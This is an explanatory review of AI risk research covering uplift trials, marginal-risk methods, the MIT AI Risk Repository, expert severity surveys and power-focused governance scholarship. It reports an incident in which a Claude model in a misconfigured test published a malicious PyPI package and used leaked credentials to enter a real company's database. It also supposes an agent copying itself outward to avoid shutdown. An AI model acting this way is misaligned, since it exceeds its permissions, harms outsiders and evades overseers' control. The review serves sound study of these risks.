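The early experiments tested models that are now long out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that OpenAI gave 100 participants tasks related to biological threats and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy slightly at most, and the effect was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND asked 15 teams to plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). Kapoor and colleagues cited both results and added that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

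*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instructors or written protocols on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

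Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. That group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against an enormous effect, but not against a moderate one. With groups of this size, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to more than 20%.

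Bad advice from the models contributed to the result, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Many readers had attributed it to beginners' lack of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that comes from experience. The researchers, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA before joining them together. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had asked for the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory bench. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. The models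 of 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

The evidence from work done entirely on computers is stronger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without models. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored internet-only experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The models often scored even higher on their own, which suggests that the beginners were not getting the most out of them.

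In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, studied attack planning, a task that falls between answering questions and working in a laboratory. People with limited scientific training planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used only public tools, another had a model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, so a single figure for all four types of weapon would have been misleading.

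When the UK government presented the first trends report from its AI institute, it said that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. Hong and colleagues' findings support this for individual steps such as growing cells, but not for the whole process. Laboratory inexperience may still be weak protection against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills.

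### An experiment in cyberattack

AISI commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half could use models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

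Most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for beginners and five for people with technical backgrounds. AI helped beginners most with the first questions, so its main effect may have been to get them started and keep them going. But half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and many of those had to ask several more times. An open model without safeguards would not have slowed them down with refusals, so the trial may understate what such a model adds.

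### Many small additions

Ziosi and colleagues objected that AI companies' own assessments can hide a large total increase in risk behind a series of small steps, and the same objection applies to marginal risk. In a hypothetical case, 2% of untrained people can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with existing tools. If five successive models each raise that figure by one percentage point, it reaches 7%.

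| Invented release | Success rate after release | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |

Suppose five successive models each raise the success rate by one percentage point, taking it from 2% to 7%. Developers who have promised to hold back any model that adds more than two points could release all five, even though the models together more than triple the success rate. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, but only about 270 for a rise from 2% to 7%. Measuring from a fixed starting point therefore shows the total rise and requires far fewer participants.

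Advice on releasing open models can have the same problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open model with existing tools and proprietary models, and treats the added risk as minimal if the model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. By that standard, a sixth model that matched the fifth would add almost no risk, even though 7% of untrained people could now complete the procedure.

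Defenders of the method can reply that an analyst need not use the latest model as her baseline. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so a regulator could compare every new model with the technology of, say, 2022. Defenders can also point out that one percentage point is the right figure for a decision about the fifth model alone, because blocking it would not remove the other four. Both replies are sound, but the first works only if somebody fixes the baseline in advance, because developers have an obvious reason to choose a recent one.

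The risk can also change after release, as users find ways round a model's safeguards or retrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends deciding beforehand which events should prompt a new comparison. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Rare disasters

Researchers cannot estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic by counting past ones. Twenty years without a particular kind of attack would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability of almost 14%. If a model raised that probability by one percentage point, the historical record would not show the increase for a very long time.

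Experiments avoid this problem by measuring a step towards the disaster, such as growing cells or writing a plan, but somebody still has to translate the result into a probability of real harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes one attempt. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the 2025 laboratory trial found a fivefold improvement from models. This is an informed opinion and could easily be wrong, but the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

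The defenders answer that scarce data are a reason to collect more and to be open about what remains unknown. Kapoor and colleagues include uncertainty as a separate step and ask governments to fund independent research on misuse. A co-author of the 2025 trial, writing for the model-testing organisation METR (2026), says the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also showed how well beginners do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

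Trials like this are slow, however. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which companies released four new frontier models. The co-author proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between. If a trial revealed a problem with a closed model, the company could tighten its safeguards. He makes an exception for releases that nobody can reverse. This is a serious problem for a method designed to assess open-weight models, because thousands of people might have copies of a model by the time a trial showed it was dangerous. There is a separate dispute over whether governments should act before such evidence is available.

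The trials also provide little evidence about trained scientists, who may need less help to become dangerous. Measuring the effect on them would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and a test involving original weapons research could itself be hazardous.

### Systems that act on their own

The method is least useful for an AI system that pursues a harmful goal without a human attacker. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its computer network, and the agent starts copying itself to outside machines to avoid being shut down. This threat did not exist before the agent did, so the risk without the agent is zero, and the agent's marginal risk equals its total risk.

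An analyst could use another baseline, such as an earlier model or a dishonest employee with the same passwords, but each would capture only part of the danger and leave out what is new about it. An employee cannot make a thousand copies of himself, and an earlier model may have been too weak to try.

Kapoor and colleagues restrict their framework to deliberate misuse by people. They set aside what they call speculative scenarios of AI takeover and acknowledge that the method cannot account for risks that nobody has yet understood. They expect researchers to need other approaches for these. Narayanan and Kapoor later addressed the problem more fully in an essay. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep advanced AI under control by largely familiar means. Experiments on marginal risk cannot settle that argument, because it is about how AI will develop.

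### Why the method suits computer scientists

Computer scientists usually report a new algorithm's performance against a baseline, with everything else kept as similar as possible. Marginal risk lets them treat a political question the same way. They can test the claim that open models help terrorists by measuring the difference between two groups, with a margin of error that other researchers can check. A finding of no difference is still worth publishing. Some of the same researchers also produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose.

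They also have a professional interest in open models. Kapoor and colleagues list 11 studies that depended on such models, on subjects ranging from marking AI-generated text to analysing brain recordings. Researchers who use these models every day know their benefits and would lose a good deal if governments restricted them. This could make them slow to recognise a risk, although they did report a considerable one involving sexual images.

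Most of the large experiments have come from RAND, Amazon, the data company Scale AI, and Active Site, the organisation behind the 2025 laboratory trial. These organisations had the staff and money to recruit participants and supervise them for weeks. Stanford and Princeton contributed mainly by specifying what such experiments should compare.

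## MIT and others: classifying every kind of AI risk

An experiment on marginal risk needs a specific threat to measure, such as a beginner growing a virus or breaking into a network. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with colleagues at the University of Queensland and elsewhere to list the possible threats. They built a *risk repository*, a database of risks collected from many documents and sorted with a *taxonomy*, or set of defined categories. The risks range from offensive chatbots to AI systems that escape human control.

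Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) argue in *The AI Risk Repository* that researchers, companies and governments use the same words for different problems. Privacy, one of their examples, can refer to a model repeating medical records from its training data, a model guessing a user's religion from her questions, or employees pasting trade secrets into a chatbot, as Samsung staff did with ChatGPT. If a regulator asked three companies whether they had dealt with privacy, each could answer honestly about a different problem.

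A shared list also shows what individual documents leave out. The current version of the repository has 24 detailed categories. The documents it draws on cover eight of them on average, and the broadest covers 20. A company that based its safety checklist on a typical document would miss two-thirds of the categories. Such omissions matter most for harms that have not happened yet, because there are no victims to point them out.

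### Building the repository

Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. In April 2024 they publicly registered their plan and searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They excluded documents that were not in English, covered only one industry or one kind of risk, or only discussed someone else's classification. They added the exclusion for documents on one kind of risk after registering the plan.

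Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions and moved the most promising records to the top. Their criteria for stopping included seeing 50 irrelevant records in a row and finding all four papers they already knew to be important. They found only three, because the software had ranked the fourth several thousand places down. After they switched to a different ranking method, each reviewer found the missing paper within two records. The team then checked the references and citations of the documents it had chosen, and asked their authors what it had missed.

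Five researchers copied the risks into a database, keeping the original wording and page numbers. The first release, in August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents.

Slattery and colleagues then sorted the risks into two taxonomies, because some authors had classified risks by cause and others by the resulting harm. For each taxonomy, they tried to sort the risks with an existing scheme and changed its categories when something did not fit. They based the taxonomy of causes on a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. For harms, they used a 2022 paper on language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind. Weidinger's six areas had no good place for the failures and unsafe behaviour of AI systems themselves, so the MIT team added a seventh, which is now the largest.

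The repository has more than doubled since then. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more documents and about 200 more risks. The current account, *The AI risk repository* (2026), published in the journal *Patterns*, describes 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

### Causes and domains

The *causal taxonomy* classifies each risk by who or what causes it, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Coders follow the original author's description rather than judging the cause themselves.

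| Question | Answer | First release, 2024 | Current version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | Humans | 34% | 38% |
| | An AI system | 51% | 42% |
| | Other or unclear | 15% | 20% |
| With what intent? | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other or unclear | 27% | 30% |
| When? | Before deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | After deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other or unclear | 24% | 25% |

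The most common combination is a person deliberately misusing a deployed system (18% of risks), followed by a deployed system causing harm unintentionally (14%). The share of risks that authors attribute to AI systems fell by nine percentage points between the two versions. This drop reflects the 31 documents added in between and isn't evidence about whether AI systems became safer.

The *domain taxonomy* sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

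| Domain | Examples | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased hiring; hate speech | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data; attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False medical advice; loss of a shared view of reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Propaganda; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud | 16% | 73% |
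| Human–computer interaction | Emotional dependence; loss of autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job losses; concentrated power; races between developers | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflict with human goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability | 26% | 78% |

Coders could place 1,506 of the 1,725 risks, or 87%, in a domain. The first release had 23 subdomains, and the team later added one for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding to raise prices.

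### Sorting one incident

A security test that went wrong shows how the taxonomies work and where coders could disagree. Anthropic described it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During routine pre-release testing, the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. The model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

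Claude set out to put a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and first tried to get one by finding cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter a real security company's database.

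The obvious cause is an AI system, since Claude decided to publish the package. A coder could also reasonably answer "human", because people had misconfigured the test and told the model to attack something, or "other" if she thought the two equally responsible.

Intent is harder to classify. Claude published the package on purpose, as a step towards its goal, but Anthropic and its partner expected no harm to outsiders. Even a coder who considers only Claude has to decide what it expected to happen. Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and if it believed this, the real damage would be unintentional. Anthropic tested this by rerunning parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real. Claude became more likely to mention possible harm but largely carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

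Slattery and colleagues treat a system as deployed when end users, not just developers, are using it, so the test came before deployment. Someone classifying the risk might still call it post-deployment because the damage occurred on strangers' computers. That choice would considerably change how rare the risk appears, since unintentional harm by an AI system makes up 2% of the repository before deployment and 14% after it.

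At least four subdomains are plausible, because Claude acted against its developer's wishes, used dangerous hacking abilities, and behaved badly in a situation nobody had prepared it for, and the faulty test environment was a security weakness. The subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons is a weaker fit than its name suggests, because it is meant for people who use AI to attack others, and nobody had intended an attack on a real company. The best choice is probably "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", because its definition includes breaches of ethical standards. Its name fits less well, as Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond the exercise.

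The rule of following the author's account can also put the same event in different categories, depending on which report the coder reads. When Anthropic first reported the incident in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered the incident closer to an operational failure, which points to a human cause and perhaps a security weakness. By September the company had concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, which points to an AI system in conflict with human values.

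One person coded each risk in the repository and discussed it with the team when necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. Even two people who agreed 85% of the time on each of the three causal questions would agree on all three only 61% of the time, if their disagreements were independent.

### Classifying by rules or by responsibility

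Other academics have built taxonomies for narrower purposes. Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues based *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* on eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies. The team, which included Stanford researchers, identified 314 risk categories and arranged them in four levels. The top level consists of system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

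Each of these risks appears in a government or company rule, so readers can compare what governments regulate with what companies forbid their users to do. The categories are also specific enough for testing. A companion benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, has 5,694 prompts that test how models respond to requests in each category. A developer could find, for example, that a model refuses to write malware but helps with fraud, a difference that would be hard to detect with a category as broad as "malicious use".

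AIR 2024 can include only risks that its 24 source policies mention, so it is useful for surveying existing rules but poorly suited to discovering new dangers. Slattery and colleagues found that it covered 11 of their 24 subdomains, none of them in AI system safety.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, both at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, sort risks into six types by responsibility in *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (2023). They ask whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. In the first type, *diffusion of responsibility*, many developers contribute to the harm and none is individually accountable. Responsibility is clearer in the other types. In the second, a system has a much bigger effect than its creators expected, as in a laboratory leak. In the third, the creators expected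 a large effect but not a harmful one. In the fourth, they knowingly accept harm as a side effect of making money. The last two types are deliberate harm by criminals and by states.

The PyPI incident was much too small to be a societal-scale risk. A far more damaging version would probably count as an effect bigger than the AI's creators expected. Someone classifying it this way would need to know what Anthropic anticipated, but not what Claude believed about its surroundings. That helps a court or regulator, which can question a company's staff and punish the company if the staff were careless.

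But the scheme is less useful for finding technical problems. An AI system with badly chosen goals could fit several of Critch and Russell's types, depending on what its developers knew and whether they cared. Translating one scheme into another can also leave out a lot. Slattery and colleagues matched the Berkeley paper to only four subdomains: cyberattacks and weapons, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. They did not match it to conflict between AI and human goals, although Russell is best known for his work on that problem.

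### What the counts measure

The number of documents that mention a risk measures how much attention authors pay to it, not how likely or serious it is. Authors may discuss a risk because it is dangerous, easy to study, already in the news, or part of an earlier classification they are adapting. Weidinger led three of the repository's 74 documents, so these are hardly independent opinions. Her 2021 and 2022 papers each cover 13 subdomains, and the 2022 paper also supplied most of the repository's original domains.

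The share of risks can be even more misleading, because it depends on how finely authors divide their subject. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the risks and unfair discrimination for 6%, but almost twice as many documents discuss discrimination (63% compared with 33%). Multi-agent risks make up 3% of the total and competitive dynamics 1%, although three times as many documents mention competitive dynamics. One of the few documents on multi-agent risks covers only that subdomain.

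The ranking also depends partly on where the team drew the boundaries between overlapping subdomains. A model that helps a terrorist design a virus, for example, could count as a weapons risk or a dangerous capability. Each of these subdomains contains about 5% of the risks, fewer than several others, including toxic content. If the team merged them, they would contain about 10% and form the largest subdomain in the repository.

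Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, and that only evidence outside their review could show how much attention each risk deserves. They assign each risk to the single most relevant subdomain to avoid counting it twice, but choosing that subdomain still requires judgement. They also argue that a low count can be a useful warning. For example, only two documents discuss the welfare of AI systems, and the team thinks the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out that such systems have feelings. But a low count could also mean that most authors had good reason to ignore a risk.

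### Incidents, remedies and an expert ranking

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, has since added a tracker that classifies reported incidents by domain, cause and severity. It has also added a database of possible *mitigations*, or ways to reduce risks, from technical controls to rules about who is accountable. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to classify more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents.

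These collections use the same risk categories, so people can compare them. A regulator interested in fraud can look up which cases the press has reported and which laws already apply. But newspapers are more likely to report a faked video of a politician than a faulty program that quietly rejects benefit claims. The initiative advises users not to confuse reported incidents with predicted risks, or a list of mitigations with evidence that they work.

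*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, is the most direct reply to the criticism about severity. It used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations took no further measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

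The table compares the five risks that the experts considered most severe without further measures with their places in the repository.

| Risk | Share of risks in repository | Share of documents | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 5% | 60% | 3.49 | 21.0% |
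| Concentration of power | 4% | 41% | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3% | 37% | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts' priorities are quite different from a ranking based on the number of risks in each subdomain. Competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems, shares first place despite making up only 1% of the repository. Lack of capability or robustness, one of the repository's largest subdomains, is not among the top five. The differences among the five are too small to say which is worst.

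The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing more were done. With practical measures, five remained above 10% and none fell below 5%. The definition of "catastrophe" was broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some AI risks already caused more damage than that in a year. An expert who gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe may have been thinking mainly of financial losses.

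The experts were also specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, particularly about their own subjects. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The survey is better evidence about severity than the repository's counts, but it still records opinions and uses the same overlapping categories.

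Peter Slattery told MIT Sloan that a main purpose of the survey was "trying to figure out who needs to do what differently". The experts thought that users and the public were most vulnerable to the risks and that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies were most responsible for reducing them. The initiative concludes on its page *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. This may be right, but it goes beyond the survey, which did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

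### Why the work suits academics

A public dataset can earn its creators citations for years, and universities value citations when they judge researchers. Classifications are cited especially often. Weidinger's 2021 paper, for example, had 1,106 citations on Google Scholar by November 2025. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists can all cite the MIT repository for a definition, even if they disagree about which risks are serious. The repository is free to copy and has already led to a preprint, a journal article and the expert survey. Well over a hundred survey participants became co-authors, including Marta Ziosi of Oxford and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

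The method is also familiar to journal editors. Systematic reviews are common in medicine and psychology, and two of the repository's authors work at the University of Queensland's School of Psychology. A reviewer can check how the team searched for documents and coded the risks without settling how dangerous AI will become. The work also requires no laboratory or access to unreleased models. The team's stated reason for the work, the confusion over terms, is a real problem, and these advantages do not prove that the team chose the subject to help its members' careers.

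Keeping the dataset current is less rewarding, partly because few journals would publish an article about a handful of additions. The team reviews new documents twice a year, and between March and December 2025 it accepted nine of the 78 suggestions it received. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the repository, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the expert survey. Slattery and colleagues say that the repository's future depends on continued institutional support. They have promised to label it a static archive if they can no longer update it.

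## Harvard and others: starting from rights, institutions and power

The experts in MIT's survey ranked races between developers and concentrated power among the five most severe AI risks. Some academics, many at Harvard, think these two problems cause the others and start their research with them. They study who gains power from AI, whose rights it affects, and which courts, regulators or voters can hold its developers to account.

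Suppose a company has built a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Its engineers put the chance of that at one in a thousand, and its directors release the model because a competitor is about to release a similar one. The shareholders receive the profits, while people who have never used the product bear almost all the risk. A more accurate test would have improved the estimate, but the directors would still have had the same reasons to go ahead, and nobody else would have had the authority to stop them. On this view, a catastrophe would be one result of badly distributed power, and researchers who study only the models could miss its cause. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of chemical companies, which polluted water systems until regulators made them bear the cost.

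The same concern applies to safety measures. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can keep them from terrorists, but it can also keep them from its political opponents or the competitors of a favoured company. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this danger in their report on computing power. Researchers who start from power would first ask who supervises the people running the controls, and then how well the controls work.

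### The Allen Lab's argument

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher, directs the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at Harvard Kennedy School. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* applies her theory of *power-sharing liberalism* to technology. According to the theory, a just society needs political equality and broad participation as well as individual rights.

The argument has four premises. The first is that technology should advance human flourishing, and Allen and colleagues do not accept consumer demand as proof that a risky product does so. The second is that people cannot flourish without autonomy, which includes *negative liberties*, such as privacy and freedom of conscience, and *positive liberties*, such as voting and standing for office. The third is that autonomy requires democracy, because everyone lives under rules that society makes. The fourth is that autonomy also requires economic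 power, so AI should extend what workers can do and keep them in the productive economy, even if replacing them would make everyone richer.

The third premise goes well beyond ordinary consumer protection. If a company's AI ran a city's schools, housing and police fairly and without error, but no resident could question its decisions or vote it out, the residents would still have their privacy and safety. On Allen's theory, however, they would have lost something essential, and no test of the system's accuracy would reveal the loss.

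Allen and colleagues therefore want regulators to look beyond a system's own faults. They distinguish *capability risk*, which comes from what a system does, from *interaction risk*, which comes from its effects on the people and institutions around it. A program that advises judges on bail poses a capability risk if it learned racial bias from old cases. Even an unbiased program poses an interaction risk if judges rely on it so heavily that the public stops trusting the courts.

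They then set out six tasks for government.

| Task | Examples of what the paper proposes |
|---|---|
| Prevent or reduce harm from making and using AI | Existing agencies enforce rights and consumer law; a new AI regulator coordinates them |
| Detect and control new abilities | Licences for laboratories; tests during training and before release; publicly owned computing power |
| Block bad actors | Audits, security testing and tools that identify synthetic content |
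| Steer AI towards public goods | Public research money for health, education and civic uses |
| Recruit expertise | Staff with ethics training in every agency; an expectation of national service for technical graduates |
| Strengthen democratic control | Ranked-choice or approval voting; non-partisan primaries; digital tools for public participation |

The second task amounts to frontier governance. Allen and colleagues want the regulator to license laboratories that expect to produce models with new abilities, and government departments to test those models for catastrophic risks. They also propose an international agreement against the unregulated release of open models. The Stanford and Princeton group would not accept measures this strict without evidence of marginal risk. The proposals show that researchers concerned with power can also take the risks of frontier systems seriously.

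The weakest step in the argument is the one from the premises to the voting reforms. Allen and colleagues recommend the reforms because they might discourage negative campaigning, encourage coalitions, make elections cheaper and reduce the damage done by bots, but they also ask political scientists to keep studying the reforms. A legislature elected by ranked choice could still be slow, badly informed or afraid of losing an AI company to another country. Allen and colleagues also discuss extinction, copyright and conditions in mines, but they do not say which a government should deal with first if it cannot deal with them all.

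### What Harvard's centres added

An earlier paper by the Allen Lab's researchers, *How AI Fails Us*, had criticised predictions of extreme AI risk, so the roadmap's licensing plan was a considerable addition. Harvard's two larger centres had also worked on AI for years before 2023.

The Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab launched the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative in 2017, with fairness, human autonomy and justice as its stated values. According to Harvard Law School, it began with $27 million from the Knight, Hewlett and Omidyar organisations, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* explains that the first grants included money for nine organisations to strengthen civil society's voice.

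The centre's more recent interest in AI agents began in spring 2025, when its faculty director, Jonathan Zittrain, taught a course on agents and the law with Jordi Weinstock and Josh Joseph. On the first day they had an OpenAI agent order cookies for the class, and Joseph had to intervene several times, including when it tried to send them to Portugal. Joseph became the centre's first chief AI scientist that summer. By January 2026, Joseph (2026) thought that coding agents were better at writing software than most junior engineers he had worked with. He described one project to measure and control how independently agents act, and another to detect whether a model is following its user's instructions or ones its provider has trained into it.

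The Berkman Klein Center also closed its Institute for Rebooting Social Media in 2025, a year in which the federal government cut much of Harvard's research funding. The closure is poor evidence that AI displaced social media as a subject, because the institute was planned as a three-year project and the centre's Applied Social Media Lab continued. The centre's account of 2025 includes work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and a panel that brought together rival camps in the AI debate. It includes no tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, no thresholds for intolerable risk and no methods of verifying how a company trained a model.

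The Belfer Center, at the Kennedy School, mainly studies power between states. Its 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, made reducing catastrophic risk one of three goals for American policy. Allen and Chan studied nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber weapons and biotechnology, and found that safety improved when governments created organisations responsible for it and gave them enough money and authority. They recommended dedicated AI safety organisations in the defence department and the intelligence services, six years before Britain opened its AI Safety Institute.

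In September 2024 the Belfer Center (2024) launched a programme on emerging technology whose director, Michael McQuade, included "managing extreme risks" in its mission. One of its first fellows was Anka Reuel, who led the catalogue of open problems in technical AI governance. According to the Belfer Center, the programme started two initiatives in 2025, one on biosecurity and AI-enabled biotechnology and another to develop AI tools for diplomacy and crisis management. The fellows' seminars for 2026–27 cover subjects including AI governance in the global South, European dependence on American cloud companies and the economics of lunar helium. None of the six seminar titles the Belfer Center lists concerns loss of control over AI.

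### The humanities centres at Cambridge and Oxford

Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies both power and frontier risk. The philosopher Stephen Cave led it from its opening. In 2023 the university grouped it with CSER and a third centre in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as director. One of the Leverhulme programmes compares machine intelligence with that of animals and children. Another, run with the University of Bonn, examines how digital technology could serve social justice and sustainability. Most of the centre's work on advanced AI is in AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme it shares with CSER.

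Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is part of the Faculty of Philosophy and began with a 2019 gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law and human rights, became its first director in 2020. Its fellowship programme has supported work on an international bill of human rights for AI, and its researchers have helped care providers agree on responsible uses of chatbots in social care. The institute leaves most work on tests and technical standards to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

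In a 2022 essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas criticised treating ethics as a matter of satisfying people's preferences as fully as possible. He thinks that values are plural, and that procedures and participation matter as well as results. A defendant may have good reason to want a human judge even if a machine would reach the correct verdict more often. If that is right, a superintelligent system that governed well could still wrong the people it governed. Researchers who define safety as the absence of disaster would have no reason to object to such a system.

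### An agent that buys insurance

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that acts on its user's behalf, in September 2026. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares such agents with estate agents and insurance brokers, who also act for others and do not always serve them well. An agent asked to renew a woman's home insurance, for example, might be run by a company that earns a commission from one of the insurers.

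A researcher at the Berkman Klein Center would want to know whether an AI agent choosing insurance for a customer favours its provider's interests over the customer's. She could offer it two policies with the same price and cover, tell it that one insurer is its provider's commercial partner, and switch that label between the two at random. An agent loyal to the customer should choose the partner about half the time. If the agent chose the partner in 120 of 200 trials, the probability of a result at least that far from half by chance would be about 0.6%. She would then need a lawyer to say whether the provider had broken a duty to the customer.

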